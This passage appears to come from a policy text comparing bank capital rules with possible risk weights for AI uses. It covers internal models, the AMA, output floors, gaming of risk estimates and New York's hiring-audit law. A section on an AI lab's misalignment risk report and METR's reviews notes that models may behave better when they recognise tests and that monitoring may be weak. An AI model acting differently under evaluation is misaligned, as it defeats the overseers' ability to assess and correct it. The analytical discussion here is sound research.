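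The table allows only for chance variation in the number of losses, not for errors in the average claim, later changes to the model or failures that hit many clients together. No multiplier works for a use with no losses on record, because any multiple of zero is zero. The insurer can instead use the rule from the robotaxi example and assume that up to three losses could have occurred. If the invoice agent has run for two years without a loss, that gives a frequency of 1.5 losses a year, which is probably far too high for a €10 million fraud. It would be more sensible to count the agent at its payout cap, as under the precautionary rule.

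## Standard formulas and internal models

A regulator can set a standard formula, with weights and multipliers that apply to every firm, or let each firm estimate its own risk with an internal model that the regulator has approved. In a standard formula for AI loan screening, the regulator might assume two wrongful refusals per 1,000 applications at every bank. A bank with an internal model could instead use the rate from its own audits.

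Bank regulators began to accept internal models in 1996, but since about 2013 they have mostly restricted their use. The case for internal models has three premises: firms know their own risks better than regulators do, finer measurement gives firms better incentives, and supervisors can check the models.

### Do firms know their own risks better?

A bank has more information than its regulator. It sees every late payment and knows which of its computer systems are about to fail. But if that information led to accurate estimates, banks rating the same assets should get similar results. In 2013 the Basel Committee published two studies of whether they did.

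In *Analysis of Risk-Weighted Assets for Market Risk*, 15 banks ran their models on the same hypothetical trading portfolios. For the most diversified portfolio, the capital requirement ranged from €13.4 million to €34.2 million. Some of this gap came from the different multipliers supervisors had given the banks, and some came from the banks' modelling choices.

*Analysis of Risk-Weighted Assets for Credit Risk in the Banking Book* compared how 32 banks rated the same governments, banks and large companies. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10%, these differences could raise or lower the ratio by as much as two percentage points, although 22 of the 32 banks were within one point. The study also found that up to three-quarters of the variation in average risk weights between banks reflected real differences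 in their assets. The models were much better at ranking borrowers than at setting the level of a charge, because large companies and governments rarely default and banks had little data for estimating the level.

Most AI uses have even less data, so it would be surprising if firms' own models agreed any better. A regulator could check this cheaply, without any loss records, by describing the same twenty deployments to ten insurers and asking each for an expected loss. Wide disagreement would show that at least some of the estimates were badly wrong, but insurers that had all copied the same assumption could agree closely and still be wrong.

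### Incentives and checks

The argument about incentives is strongest where a standard formula is crude. Basel I's single risk weight for companies made weak borrowers more profitable than strong ones. Similarly, a flat charge for AI loan screening gives a bank no reason to buy a more accurate system, whereas a charge set by an internal model would fall with the error rate.

However, a bank that uses its own model can also lower its requirement by choosing favorable assumptions, and there is evidence that some banks deliberately under-reported their risks. A bank also gains nothing from a lower modeled figure if another rule sets its requirement. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, explains that the largest US banks must calculate their capital ratios both with and without internal models and meet the stricter result. Official estimates reproduced by Debevoise (2026), another law firm, put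 these banks' total capital requirement at $764 billion with models, $858 billion with the standard formula and $860 billion under whichever was stricter. The models therefore added only about $2 billion to the total, and most improvements to them would not have changed what a bank had to hold.

How well supervisors can check a model depends on what it estimates. A model of daily trading losses produces about 250 forecasts a year to compare with results, while a model of the one-in-a-thousand-year loss produces only one. Suppose the true chance of exceeding the model's estimate is 1 in 100 each year, ten times what the bank claims. The chance of ten years passing without a loss that large is still 90%, compared with 99% if the model is right. A supervisor therefore learns almost nothing from ten years without such a loss, and can only inspect how the bank built the model.

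### Modelling rare losses in banks

Operational risk is the closest banking parallel to AI risk, because it includes rare, severe losses. The Basel Committee introduced internal models for it in 2006 as part of Basel II, under the name Advanced Measurement Approaches, or AMA. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Advanced Measurement Approaches*, the rule text, required four inputs:

- the bank's own losses over at least five years, or three for a bank new to the method;
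- losses at other firms, especially where the bank might suffer rare but severe ones;
- scenarios, in which experienced managers and risk specialists estimated how large a plausible disaster could be;
- features of the business and its internal controls that could change the risk.

The bank then had to estimate a loss comparable to the one-in-a-thousand-year loss used for lending. The Basel Committee didn't prescribe a method or a statistical distribution, because it expected the techniques to keep developing. It did require a bank to weight the four inputs in a credible and verifiable way. Where losses were few but potentially enormous, a bank could give the most weight to scenarios and control factors. An insurer would also have to rely mostly on those two inputs for an AI agent that pays invoices.

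A simple calculation shows how little five years of losses can settle. Suppose a bank has ten losses a year above €100,000, so fifty in total, and that they follow a Pareto distribution, a common choice for very large losses. The chance that one of these losses exceeds x is then (100,000/x)^a, where a lower value of a means a heavier tail. With ten losses a year, the bank will have a loss above x about once in a thousand years if only 1 loss in 10,000 is that large. This gives:

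x = €100,000 × 10,000^(1/a)

If the bank estimates that a is 1.3, x is about €119 million. But with fifty losses, the 95% confidence interval for a runs from about 0.94 to 1.66. At 1.66, x is €26 million, and at 0.94 it is €1.8 billion. Two careful banks with the same loss record could defend capital requirements that differ by a factor of ten or more, even if they agree on the type of distribution.

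In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed to withdraw the AMA. It argued that the models were too complex and that banks' practices varied too widely for anyone to compare the results, which had damaged confidence in capital ratios. Shearman & Sterling (2016), a law firm, described the proposed replacement as a standard approach without modelling. The Committee adopted a version of it, the formula with the Internal Loss Multiplier, in December 2017.

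Many practitioners objected to the reforms. *Discarding the AMA could become a source of op risk*, an article in the trade magazine Risk.net, accepted that the AMA had "well-documented problems" but called the reforms "radical and ill-conceived". Peters, Shevchenko, Hassani and Chapelle (2016) argued in a longer paper that the new formula was unstable and insensitive to risk. They wanted to keep internal models but standardise how banks built them.

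The complaint about insensitivity is justified. If a bank replaces a dangerous payment system, the formula does not lower its capital requirement until the old losses drop out of its record, whereas the AMA could take the better controls into account immediately. But standardising the models would not have supplied the missing data. Requiring every bank to use the same distribution and scenarios would have made their results easier to compare, but the results could all have been wrong by the same factor of ten.

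The AMA produced lower capital figures than the standard formulas in some cases and higher ones in others. In the Basel Committee's 2008 data collection exercise, operational-risk capital was about 11% of gross income at the typical bank with its own model and 15% at the typical bank without one. The banks with models may have had better controls, or banks may have adopted models only when doing so saved them capital. In the United States, the models now produce $1,745 billion of risk-weighted assets for operational risk, almost twice the $927 billion that the proposed formula would produce, according to Debevoise's tables. One likely reason is that American banks' loss records include huge legal settlements from after the financial crisis.

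### The 72.5% floor

For lending, the Basel Committee kept internal models but limited what a bank could gain from them. Under the 2017 package, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't be lower than 72.5% of the total under the standard approaches. The Committee's timetable phases in this output floor, from 50% in January 2023 to 72.5% in January 2028.

Suppose the standard approaches give a bank risk-weighted assets of €100 billion, and its own models give €60 billion. The floor raises the modelled figure to €72.5 billion, so at 8% the bank needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4.8 billion. If it then improves its lending enough to bring the modelled figure down to €55 billion, it still needs €5.8 billion. The floor protects against over-optimistic models, but it also removes the incentive to improve lending for any bank whose modelled figure is already below it.

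The package also stopped banks from using their own estimates of loss given default for large companies and other banks, which rarely default, but still allowed them for consumer loans. This seems better than allowing or banning models altogether, because it permits models where there are enough losses to test them. Similarly, an AI regulator could let a bank use its own figure for a loan screener's common errors but not for a flaw that affects every applicant.

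A floor is only as reliable as the standard weight it is based on. If a regulator set the standard weight for clinical triage ten times too low, requiring hospitals' insurers to hold at least 72.5% of the capital it implies would provide very little protection.

### The United States drops most models

On 19 March 2026, US regulators proposed going further than the Basel Committee by ending the largest banks' use of internal models to calculate capital for credit and operational risk (Federal Reserve, *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework*, 2026). A standard formula based on business volume would set capital for operational risk, without the multiplier for past losses that regulators had proposed in 2023.

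Banks could still use models for trading losses, but under stricter rules. They would have to estimate expected shortfall, the average loss beyond a cut-off, instead of value-at-risk. They would also need a standard calculation to fall back on, which Debevoise notes would cap the modelled requirement in some circumstances. Keeping models for trading makes sense because supervisors can test forecasts most often there. But banks also have plenty of data on credit cards and car loans, so a lack of data can't be the whole reason for dropping the other models. *Regulatory Capital* (2026), published by the OCC, which regulates US national banks, lists less complexity and more consistency between banks as two of the aims.

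Banks' own judgement would still matter in one important place. A loan to a company would get a favourable weight of 65% if the bank's internal rating system classed the company as investment grade, meaning fairly unlikely to default. The bank would have to use the same system for its business decisions and have it independently validated at least once a year. Debevoise sees this as a way to use the old rating systems without letting them generate inputs to the capital calculation. The arrangement resembles a tier more than a model, because the bank decides only whether each borrower is investment grade.

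Dropping the models wouldn't by itself reduce the capital banks hold. The operational-risk formula gives a much lower figure than the AMA, but the capital the largest banks need for operational risk would rise by about 15%, from $113 billion to $130 billion. That is because the calculation that usually sets their requirement today has no separate charge for operational risk and covers it only through stress tests. Their total requirement, however, would fall by 4.8%, mostly because of accompanying changes to the stress tests and to the surcharge on the biggest banks.

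An earlier attempt in 2023 failed after opposition from banks, Congress and some of the Federal Reserve's own governors, according to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026). Only one governor voted against the new proposal. The rules were still not final on 1 December 2026, when Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026). The proposal gave no date for the rules to take effect.

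### Blending a firm's figures with the market's

EU insurance law offers a middle course. Under Solvency II, which has applied since 2016, an insurer can use the standard formula, a full internal model, or the standard formula with some of its own parameters. For the last option, the insurer needs its supervisor's approval and has to blend its own figure with the market-wide one:

σ = c × σ_own + (1 − c) × σ_market

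Here σ is the standard deviation of the insurer's annual results as a share of its premiums, and c is a credibility factor that rises with the number of years of data. The capital requirement is roughly 3σ times the volume of business.

Suppose a liability insurer has a volume of €100 million. The market-wide σ for its premiums is 14%, but its own records suggest 8%. Ignoring its other risks, the requirement would be:

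| Years of own data | c | Blended σ | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | 0 | 14.0% | €42.0 million |
| 5 | 34% | 12.0% | €35.9 million |
| 10 | 74% | 9.6% | €28.7 million |
| 15 or more | 100% | 8.0% | €24.0 million |

For property insurance, where claims usually settle sooner, c reaches 100% after ten years.

The law fixes this schedule, so an insurer can't argue for a higher c. In Bühlmann's method, the credibility factor would also depend on how much business the insurer had and how widely insurers differed. The fixed schedule is simpler but less accurate, because a tiny insurer with fifteen years of data gets the same c as a huge one. There is also a selection problem, because insurers have little reason to apply unless their own figure is below the market's, and some of those figures will be low only through luck.

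For AI, a better schedule would count the decisions independently checked since the last major change to the model, rather than years of records, because old records go out of date quickly. Suppose the standard charge for loan screening is €1 per application and a bank's audits point to €0.50. With a c of 34%, the bank would pay €0.83. With a c of 100% and a floor of 72.5%, it would pay about €0.73. If its supplier then replaced the model, c would drop to zero and the charge would return to €1 until the bank had checked enough new decisions. This would give the bank a strong reason to keep auditing and the supplier a reason to explain what each update changed.

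### When simple rules predict better

Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England made the best-known case against complex capital rules in *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012). A dog can catch a frisbee by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant, without solving equations of motion. Haldane and Madouros argued that in finance, simple rules work better than complex ones when there is little historical data and the future may not resemble the past.

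The statistical argument is that a complex model can fit more of the true pattern, but it also fits more of the noise. Suppose a rule with one parameter misses part of the pattern, which adds 1 to its squared error, and that luck gives each observation a variance of 100. With n observations, estimating the parameter adds about 100/n. A model with twenty parameters misses nothing, but estimating them adds about 2,000/n. The complex model is more accurate only if:

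2,000/n < 1 + 100/n

This requires more than 1,900 observations. Haldane and Madouros cite an estimate by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) that a standard method for choosing the best mix of 25 assets would need about 250 years of monthly data to beat putting an equal amount in each.

They also looked at about 100 large banks just before the financial crisis. The leverage ratio, which is a bank's capital divided by its assets without risk weights, helped predict which banks would fail. The risk-weighted capital ratio was not a statistically significant predictor.

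Later tests partly supported the argument. In *Taking Uncertainty Seriously* (2014), Aikman and colleagues found that simple methods could beat complex ones at setting capital requirements when data were limited or extreme losses were common. But in *The More the Merrier?* (2021), Buckmann and colleagues compared rules for spotting the banks that failed in the crisis. Combining the leverage ratio, the risk-weighted ratio and a measure of stable funding gave fewer false alarms than using any of the three alone, so risk weights did add useful information.

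All of these tests of bank failure rely on a single crisis. The leverage ratio may have predicted failure well partly because many countries didn't enforce one at the time, so their banks had little reason to manipulate it. If regulators had relied on it alone, banks would probably have moved into riskier assets, as they could under Basel I's flat risk weight for companies.

The simplicity argument doesn't justify giving every AI use the same weight, because average losses can differ by a factor of 100 between a refund chatbot and a triage system. Ignoring that difference would cause a far larger error than the one in the example. A few wide bands based on severity would remove most of that error and require little estimation. The argument does count strongly against a model with dozens of factors for autonomy, sector, data quality and so on, because someone would have to estimate each factor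 from a handful of losses.

### Laboratories' risk reports

AI laboratories already produce something like internal models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger of catastrophe from the company's own models. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) describes it as a 186-page report on three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The part on misalignment is the most formal and sets out eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that catastrophic harm from some kinds of misalignment is likely to be mitigated.

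The inputs resemble the AMA's. Anthropic draws on experience with its earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments, scenarios for how a catastrophe could happen, and its monitoring and other controls. But it reaches a verbal judgement rather than the amount of money a bank's model produces. Its closest equivalent to a risk weight by use is its claim that catastrophic harm from customers' use of the models is unlikely compared with harm from use inside Anthropic.

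Correlation also affects how much several lines of evidence show when combined. Anthropic concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment that it hasn't detected is "very unlikely", based on four lines of evidence, each of which it describes as making such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". If each line cut the odds by a factor of five and all four were independent, together they would cut them by a factor of 625. If they shared a weakness, the reduction could be much closer to a factor of five. One possible shared weakness is that models may behave better when they recognise a test, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its assessment.

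METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has tried to validate this reasoning. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the strength of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. An assessment based on limited capabilities needs renewing whenever the models improve, which happens several times a year.

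Jurkovic and colleagues were much more critical of the method, which is the equivalent of a bank's internal model. They accepted the current risk estimate, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's approach would detect a higher risk if there were one.

METR's reviewers also worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight, so they couldn't check the underlying records. Examples that appeared only in the internal version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

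METR had more access in its later work, but less of the evidence was disclosed. It drew on extensive private data for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore can't judge most of the reasons for METR's conclusions.

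These reviews support the premise that firms know more about their own risks than outsiders do, since METR changed its view of the monitoring after seeing what Anthropic had left out of the public version. They give much less support to the premise that outsiders can check the models. The AMA required that auditors and supervisors have easy access to a model's specifications and parameters whenever they judged it necessary, while METR got the access that Anthropic agreed to give.

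A bank supervisor that rejects a bank's model can also make the bank use the standard formula. METR can only publish its opinion, and a regulator that rejected a laboratory's risk report would have no standard weights to use instead. It therefore seems sensible to agree on a crude standard formula for AI first, and only then let laboratories argue that their own estimates should replace parts of it.

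## Gaming of weights and tiers

A laboratory that is allowed to replace a standard weight with its own estimate has a reason to make that estimate low. Gaming means deliberately lowering the measured risk without lowering the actual risk. Suppose a bank reports that its AI loan screener wrongly refused 2 applicants in 1,000 this year, down from 4 last year. If the bank bought a better screener that halved the mistakes, it deserves a lower charge. If its staff checked a random sample that happened to contain few mistakes, the low figure is an honest error. But if they checked only applicants with long, clean credit histories because they knew this would produce a low figure, the bank is gaming the charge.

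A regulator who sees only the reported figure can't tell which of these happened. But across many reports, honest errors should make some figures too high and others too low, and the errors shouldn't grow when a firm has more to gain from a low figure. Most studies of banks test for a departure from one of these two patterns.

Gaming can take several forms, and some of them are legal:

- A firm under-reports an input, as the bank does when it checks only its easiest applications.
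- A provider chooses the favourable category. It might describe a tool that ranks job applicants as one that merely sorts their paperwork, to qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption from the EU's high-risk tier.
- A firm splits or relabels an activity. If a regulator counts an invoice agent at its cap of €50,000 per payment, the firm can let it pay a €90,000 invoice in two halves.
- A firm moves the activity outside the rule, for instance by buying its loan decisions from a company that the regulator doesn't supervise.
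- A developer tunes its system to the test. It trains an agent on the scenarios that an insurer uses, and the agent improves on those scenarios but nowhere else.

Firms can also exploit a rule without misreporting anything. Under Basel I, for example, strong and weak companies shared a single risk weight, so banks could lend to the weakest ones without having to hold more capital.

Banks can also game a capital ratio by inflating the capital they report. In *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, Mosk, Ongena and colleagues studied how banks responded to a European capital exercise in 2011. The banks substantially raised their reported capital by shrinking the required deductions, without a matching increase in shareholders' money or any fall in risk.

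### Banks rating the same borrowers

The most detailed evidence on risk estimates comes from Germany. *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) concluded that banks there systematically under-reported risk once Basel II let them use their own models. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 adopted internal models from 2007 onwards, one loan portfolio at a time, because supervisors had to approve each model first. For several years, the same bank therefore had some loans whose estimated default probability determined its capital requirement and others whose estimate did not affect it.

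Two of these banks could also lend to the same company, one under each regime. A German company that defaults on one loan generally defaults on all of them, so both banks were estimating the same probability of default and should have reached similar figures. In the 2021 working paper, Behn and colleagues found that the estimates that counted towards capital were 22–29% lower than those that did not, for the same company in the same year. Correcting this would raise the capital required for a typical loan by about 12.5–17.5%.

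The averages for 2008 to 2012 show the same problem without any statistical adjustment:

| | Estimate made no difference to capital | Estimate determined capital |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated default probability | 2.62% | 1.76% |
| Actual default rate | 2.17% | 2.59% |
| Interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

The estimates that determined capital were too low by about 0.8 percentage points. This is consistent with the 2016 version, in which Behn and colleagues found a gap of 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests they knew those loans were riskier than reported.

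Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital needed for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. Most of the increase came from the loans that the banks rated safest, where the average estimated default rate was 0.06% and the actual rate was 0.53%. The Basel formula is steepest at very low default probabilities, so a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital on these loans. Banks with little capital to spare under-reported default risk more than other banks did.

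The banks don't seem to have cut their estimates for existing loans when those loans moved to the new regime. Supervisors would probably have noticed such cuts. The under-estimation was concentrated in new loans, which had no earlier estimates for comparison.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared 15 very large banks that held shares of the same US loans. Their data cover 14,870 loans to 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower default probabilities for the same loan at the same time. The gap between a bank with little capital and one with plenty could reach one percentage point, enough to change the capital required for a typical loan by about a third.

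Trading losses allow a more direct test, because anyone can compare a bank's estimate with what it then lost. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly records from large American, European and Canadian banks for 2002 to 2013. If the banks' 99% models were accurate, losses should exceed their daily estimates about 0.63 times a quarter. The average over the whole period was close to that, at 0.54, but it was 0.09 in 2002–06 and 1.52 in 2007–09. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded its estimate 1.17 more times in the following quarter.

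Begley and colleagues used the Basel backtesting rule to test whether the banks hit hardest by the crisis simply had the worst models. Under the rule, the fifth miss in a year brings a surcharge and closer scrutiny. A bank therefore has a strong reason to avoid a fifth miss, but less reason to avoid a sixth, because it already faces much of the penalty. Banks just over that threshold had almost five times as many misses in the next quarter as banks just under it. Banks with five misses probably have slightly worse models than banks with four, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

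Banks may not need to falsify anything to get these results. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that the trading risk banks report depends systematically on choices such as the simulation method and how much historical data they use. They also found that banks with little equity tend to choose the less conservative methods.

### Other explanations

The banks were rating the same borrowers, so differences between their portfolios can't explain the loan results. Poor data can explain why their estimates were so scattered. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) found that nine large US banks differed substantially on the default risk of the same loans, but that only a few were systematically high or low. Much of the disagreement is therefore probably honest. But poor data wouldn't explain why banks that are short of capital produce a disproportionate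 share of the low estimates.

Plosser and Santos tested whether low-capital banks were just bolder, seeing less risk everywhere and so holding less capital. When they compared each bank with itself over time, the link between low capital and low risk estimates remained. The low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in interest rates on their loans, as if the banks had left out information they used to set those rates.

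The winner's curse is harder to rule out. Suppose five honest banks estimate a company's default probability, each with a typical error of 30%, and the bank with the lowest estimate offers the cheapest loan. The winning estimate will usually be about 30% too low. Internal models would strengthen this effect, because a lower estimate also reduces the capital the bank must hold against the loan. The effect would also show up mainly in new loans, as the German under-estimation did. Behn and colleagues accept that they can't exclude the winner's curse, and rely on the higher interest rates as evidence that the banks knew the risks, but they could work out interest rates for only about 4% of their observations.

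Behn and colleagues found the worst under-reporting among the safest loans, while Plosser and Santos found a stronger bias among riskier ones. Both attribute their results to the curve in the Basel formula. The results may differ partly because of units, since a large proportional error in a tiny probability is small in percentage points. But if the same curve can explain both patterns, neither is strong evidence that the under-reporting was intentional.

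There is strong evidence that banks' estimates were too low where low estimates saved capital, and fairly strong evidence that the capital rules caused this. The evidence of deliberate deception is weaker, and Behn and colleagues say they aren't accusing the banks of fraud. Someone setting AI weights doesn't need to settle intent, because a charge that is 30% too low leaves the same shortfall whether or not the error was deliberate. An AI insurer could suffer from the winner's curse too, since the clients it wins will tend to be those whose risk it has underestimated.

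### New York's hiring law

The best-documented AI case is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have them independently audited for racial and sex bias every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software but have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies.

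For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no visible report may use no such tool, may not know about the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may send its notices by email. It may also have decided that its tool is out of scope, put the report where nobody can find it, or withheld a bad result. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. That choice avoids the rule, but it also removes the risk to New York applicants, so it isn't gaming.

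In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. US regulators generally treat it as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. Auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail this test, but only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 80%. Employers have a plausible motive for withholding a bad ratio, because it could help a rejected applicant to sue, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines.

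Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024. The 116 audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than half included at least one ratio below 80%, so employers weren't publishing only favorable results. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, which the law allows when real data are insufficient. In some cases the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores treat all groups alike on average, so such an audit would tend to give a good result however biased the tool was. The reports don't show whether this was gaming or incompetence.

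The city was also unlikely to notice. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review by the state comptroller, published in December 2025. The city's enforcement agency had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the agency.

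### What incentives predict for the EU and for safety tests

The high-risk duties of the EU AI Act don't apply until December 2027, so any account of how firms will game them is still a prediction. Their approach is fairly easy to predict, because the tier depends heavily on the provider's stated purpose. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), whether AI inside a regulated product has a safety function also depends heavily on that stated purpose. A carmaker would have reason to describe a lane-keeping aid as a convenience, although that label won't help if a failure would endanger people.

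Many firms will also misclassify their systems by honest mistake. appliedAI's *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) applied the draft law to a sample of AI systems and found that 18% were high-risk, 42% were low-risk and 40% were unclear. A provider may wrongly put one of the unclear systems in the low tier without trying to game the rules.

*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a later study by the appliedAI Institute, offers a rough benchmark. It covers 628 German AI start-ups and more than 2,400 uses, which researchers classified using a language model and manual checks. About a quarter of the systems were likely to be high-risk. If only 5% of similar firms put their own systems in that tier after 2027, regulators should suspect that something is wrong, but they would have to examine individual systems to find out whether firms were gaming the tiers.

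If a premium or a tier depends on a safety test score, developers can also be expected to tune their systems to the test, because they benefit from a better score. A gap between test results and real behaviour wouldn't prove that a developer had done this, because a model that recognises tests could behave differently during them without anyone intending it.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to use inputs that are hard to falsify. In Germany, the interest rates on individual loans, which supervisors didn't see, seem to have predicted defaults better than the probabilities that banks reported. A bank can't easily understate an interest rate, because charging less would reduce its income. The AI equivalent might be the compensation that a supplier promises its clients for mistakes. A supplier that reports almost no errors but refuses to pay for any probably doesn't believe its own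 figure. However, firms would have to disclose confidential contracts, and the inputs that are hardest to falsify are often poor measures of risk. Revenue is hard to fake, for example, but it doesn't show whether a loan-screening system is accurate.

Regulators can use random audits to check the figures that companies report. Suppose a bank reports that its screener wrongly refuses 0.2% of applicants, but the true rate is 1%. If the regulator checks 1,500 random decisions, it should find about 15 mistakes instead of the 3 that the bank's figure implies. If it investigates any bank with eight or more mistakes, it would catch this one 98% of the time and wrongly investigate an honest bank about 1% of the time. At 20 minutes per decision, the audit would take 500 hours. Checking complex models takes much more work. The European Central Bank's review of banks' internal models, which began in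 2017, involved more than 200 on-site inspections and about 100 staff, according to Behn and colleagues. The auditors also have to be competent, as New York's experience shows. Random audits, like backtesting, reveal little about rare disasters.

A penalty deters under-prediction only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds what the firm gains. If a firm saves €1 million by under-reporting and has a 5% chance of getting caught, the penalty has to exceed €20 million. Basel's surcharge for trading models falls well short of this. Even with the maximum multiplier of 4, a bank that reported half its true risk would hold only 2 times the true figure, when it should hold 3 times. The supervisor's power to reject the model is therefore a much stronger deterrent than the surcharge. A delayed penalty is weaker still for a bank in trouble, because capital is worth more to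 it now than later. Sizova models a regulator that sets capital requirements and penalties together so that honest reporting is in the bank's interest.

Heavy penalties also punish bad luck. An honest firm that expects two claims a year has about a 5% chance of five or more in a given year. Penalties that depend on reported losses give firms a reason to hide losses, which would damage the data everyone else needs.

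A regulator could instead put every doubtful system in the higher tier until its provider shows that it belongs in the lower one. Providers would then gain nothing from an ambiguous description, but many harmless systems would have to meet the full requirements. In appliedAI's sample, this rule would increase the high-risk share from 18% to 58%. If the true share were about a quarter, as in the study of start-ups, more than half of the systems in the high tier wouldn't belong there. The rule makes most sense where it is easy to prove that a system is lower-risk, as it is for an agent that can only read files.

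Public registers let journalists, researchers and competitors do some of the checking. Gerchick and colleagues want a central collection of New York's audits, partly because some employers and auditors replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. Registration also creates paperwork. A rejected EU plan would have ended registration for exempt systems. The argument for it, reproduced in an annotated text by Fernández Hernández (2025) in *Modificacion del RIA*, was that registration would be a disproportionate burden for systems that pose no significant risk. Publishing bad results also exposes a firm to lawsuits, so a register can discourage firms from looking for problems. Legal protection for firms that publish would reduce their fear of lawsuits but make it harder for victims to use the evidence.

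A register also omits whatever firms or agencies choose not to declare. City & State (2026) reports that New York City still relies on its own agencies to disclose which AI tools they use. The city's annual report listed a record number of tools in March 2026, but the count doesn't show what share of the tools in use it covers.

For a law like New York's, the best first step would probably be to require every employer that uses scoring software to file a short signed statement saying whether the law covers it and why. The city could then check a random sample of the statements. This would cost most employers very little, and the city could punish false statements, whereas a missing audit report currently doesn't prove a violation.

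## Procyclicality: weights that rise after losses

Even an honest and accurate weight can do damage if it rises at the wrong time. Procyclicality is the tendency of requirements to tighten after losses and loosen in quiet periods, which amplifies swings in activity. The argument that risk weights cause it has four premises:

1. Weights follow recent losses.
2. Losses hit many firms at the same time.
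3. Firms that run short of capital or insurance cut their activity.
4. The cuts make conditions worse, which leads to more losses.

If all four are true, each round of losses raises the weights and helps to set off the next round.

### Bank lending after 2008

Suppose a bank has lent €10 billion to companies that each have a 1% chance of defaulting within a year. If the loans run for two and a half years and the bank would lose 45% of a loan in a default, the Basel II formula requires €7.39 of capital per €100 lent, or €739 million in total. The bank has €800 million of capital. A recession then costs it €60 million and doubles its estimate of the default probability to 2%. The requirement rises to €9.19 per €100, so the remaining €740 million can support only about €8.1 billion of loans. Unless the bank can raise new capital during the recession, it has to cut its lending by almost a fifth.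 If the risk weight had stayed fixed, €740 million would still have been just enough to support the original €10 billion.

*The Procyclical Effects of Bank Capital Regulation*, by Rafael Repullo and Javier Suarez, uses a theoretical model in which banks can't always raise new equity when they need it. The banks hold spare capital as a precaution, but rising requirements in a downturn can still cause a severe fall in lending. Repullo and Suarez also suggest that the stricter requirements may make banks more likely to survive in the long run. A smaller swing in lending is therefore not necessarily better, since it could mean more bank failures.

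Behn, Haselmann and Wachtel (2016), in *Procyclical Capital Regulation and Lending*, measured the effect in Germany after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. As in the study of under-reporting, many companies had one loan whose capital charge depended on a bank's model and another with a fixed charge. If companies had just wanted to borrow less, both loans should have shrunk by a similar amount. Capital charges on the modelled loans rose by about 0.5 percentage points, and banks cut those loans by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points more than fixed-charge loans to the same company.

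The banks couldn't have chosen which loans to move to internal models in response to the crisis, because they had filed their plans in 2006. The working-paper version, *Pro-Cyclical Capital Regulation and Lending* (2013), also found that banks with below-average capital cut their modelled loans by 2.9% more than better-capitalised banks did, as one would expect if a shortage of capital was limiting their lending. Companies couldn't easily borrow elsewhere. Total borrowing fell 5–10% more for companies that had only modelled loans than for companies that had only fixed-charge loans.

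This is good evidence for the first three premises, although it comes from one shock in one country. Behn and colleagues didn't measure whether the cuts caused further defaults, but that is plausible, since a company that can't renew a loan may fail and leave its suppliers unpaid.

### Averaging and buffers

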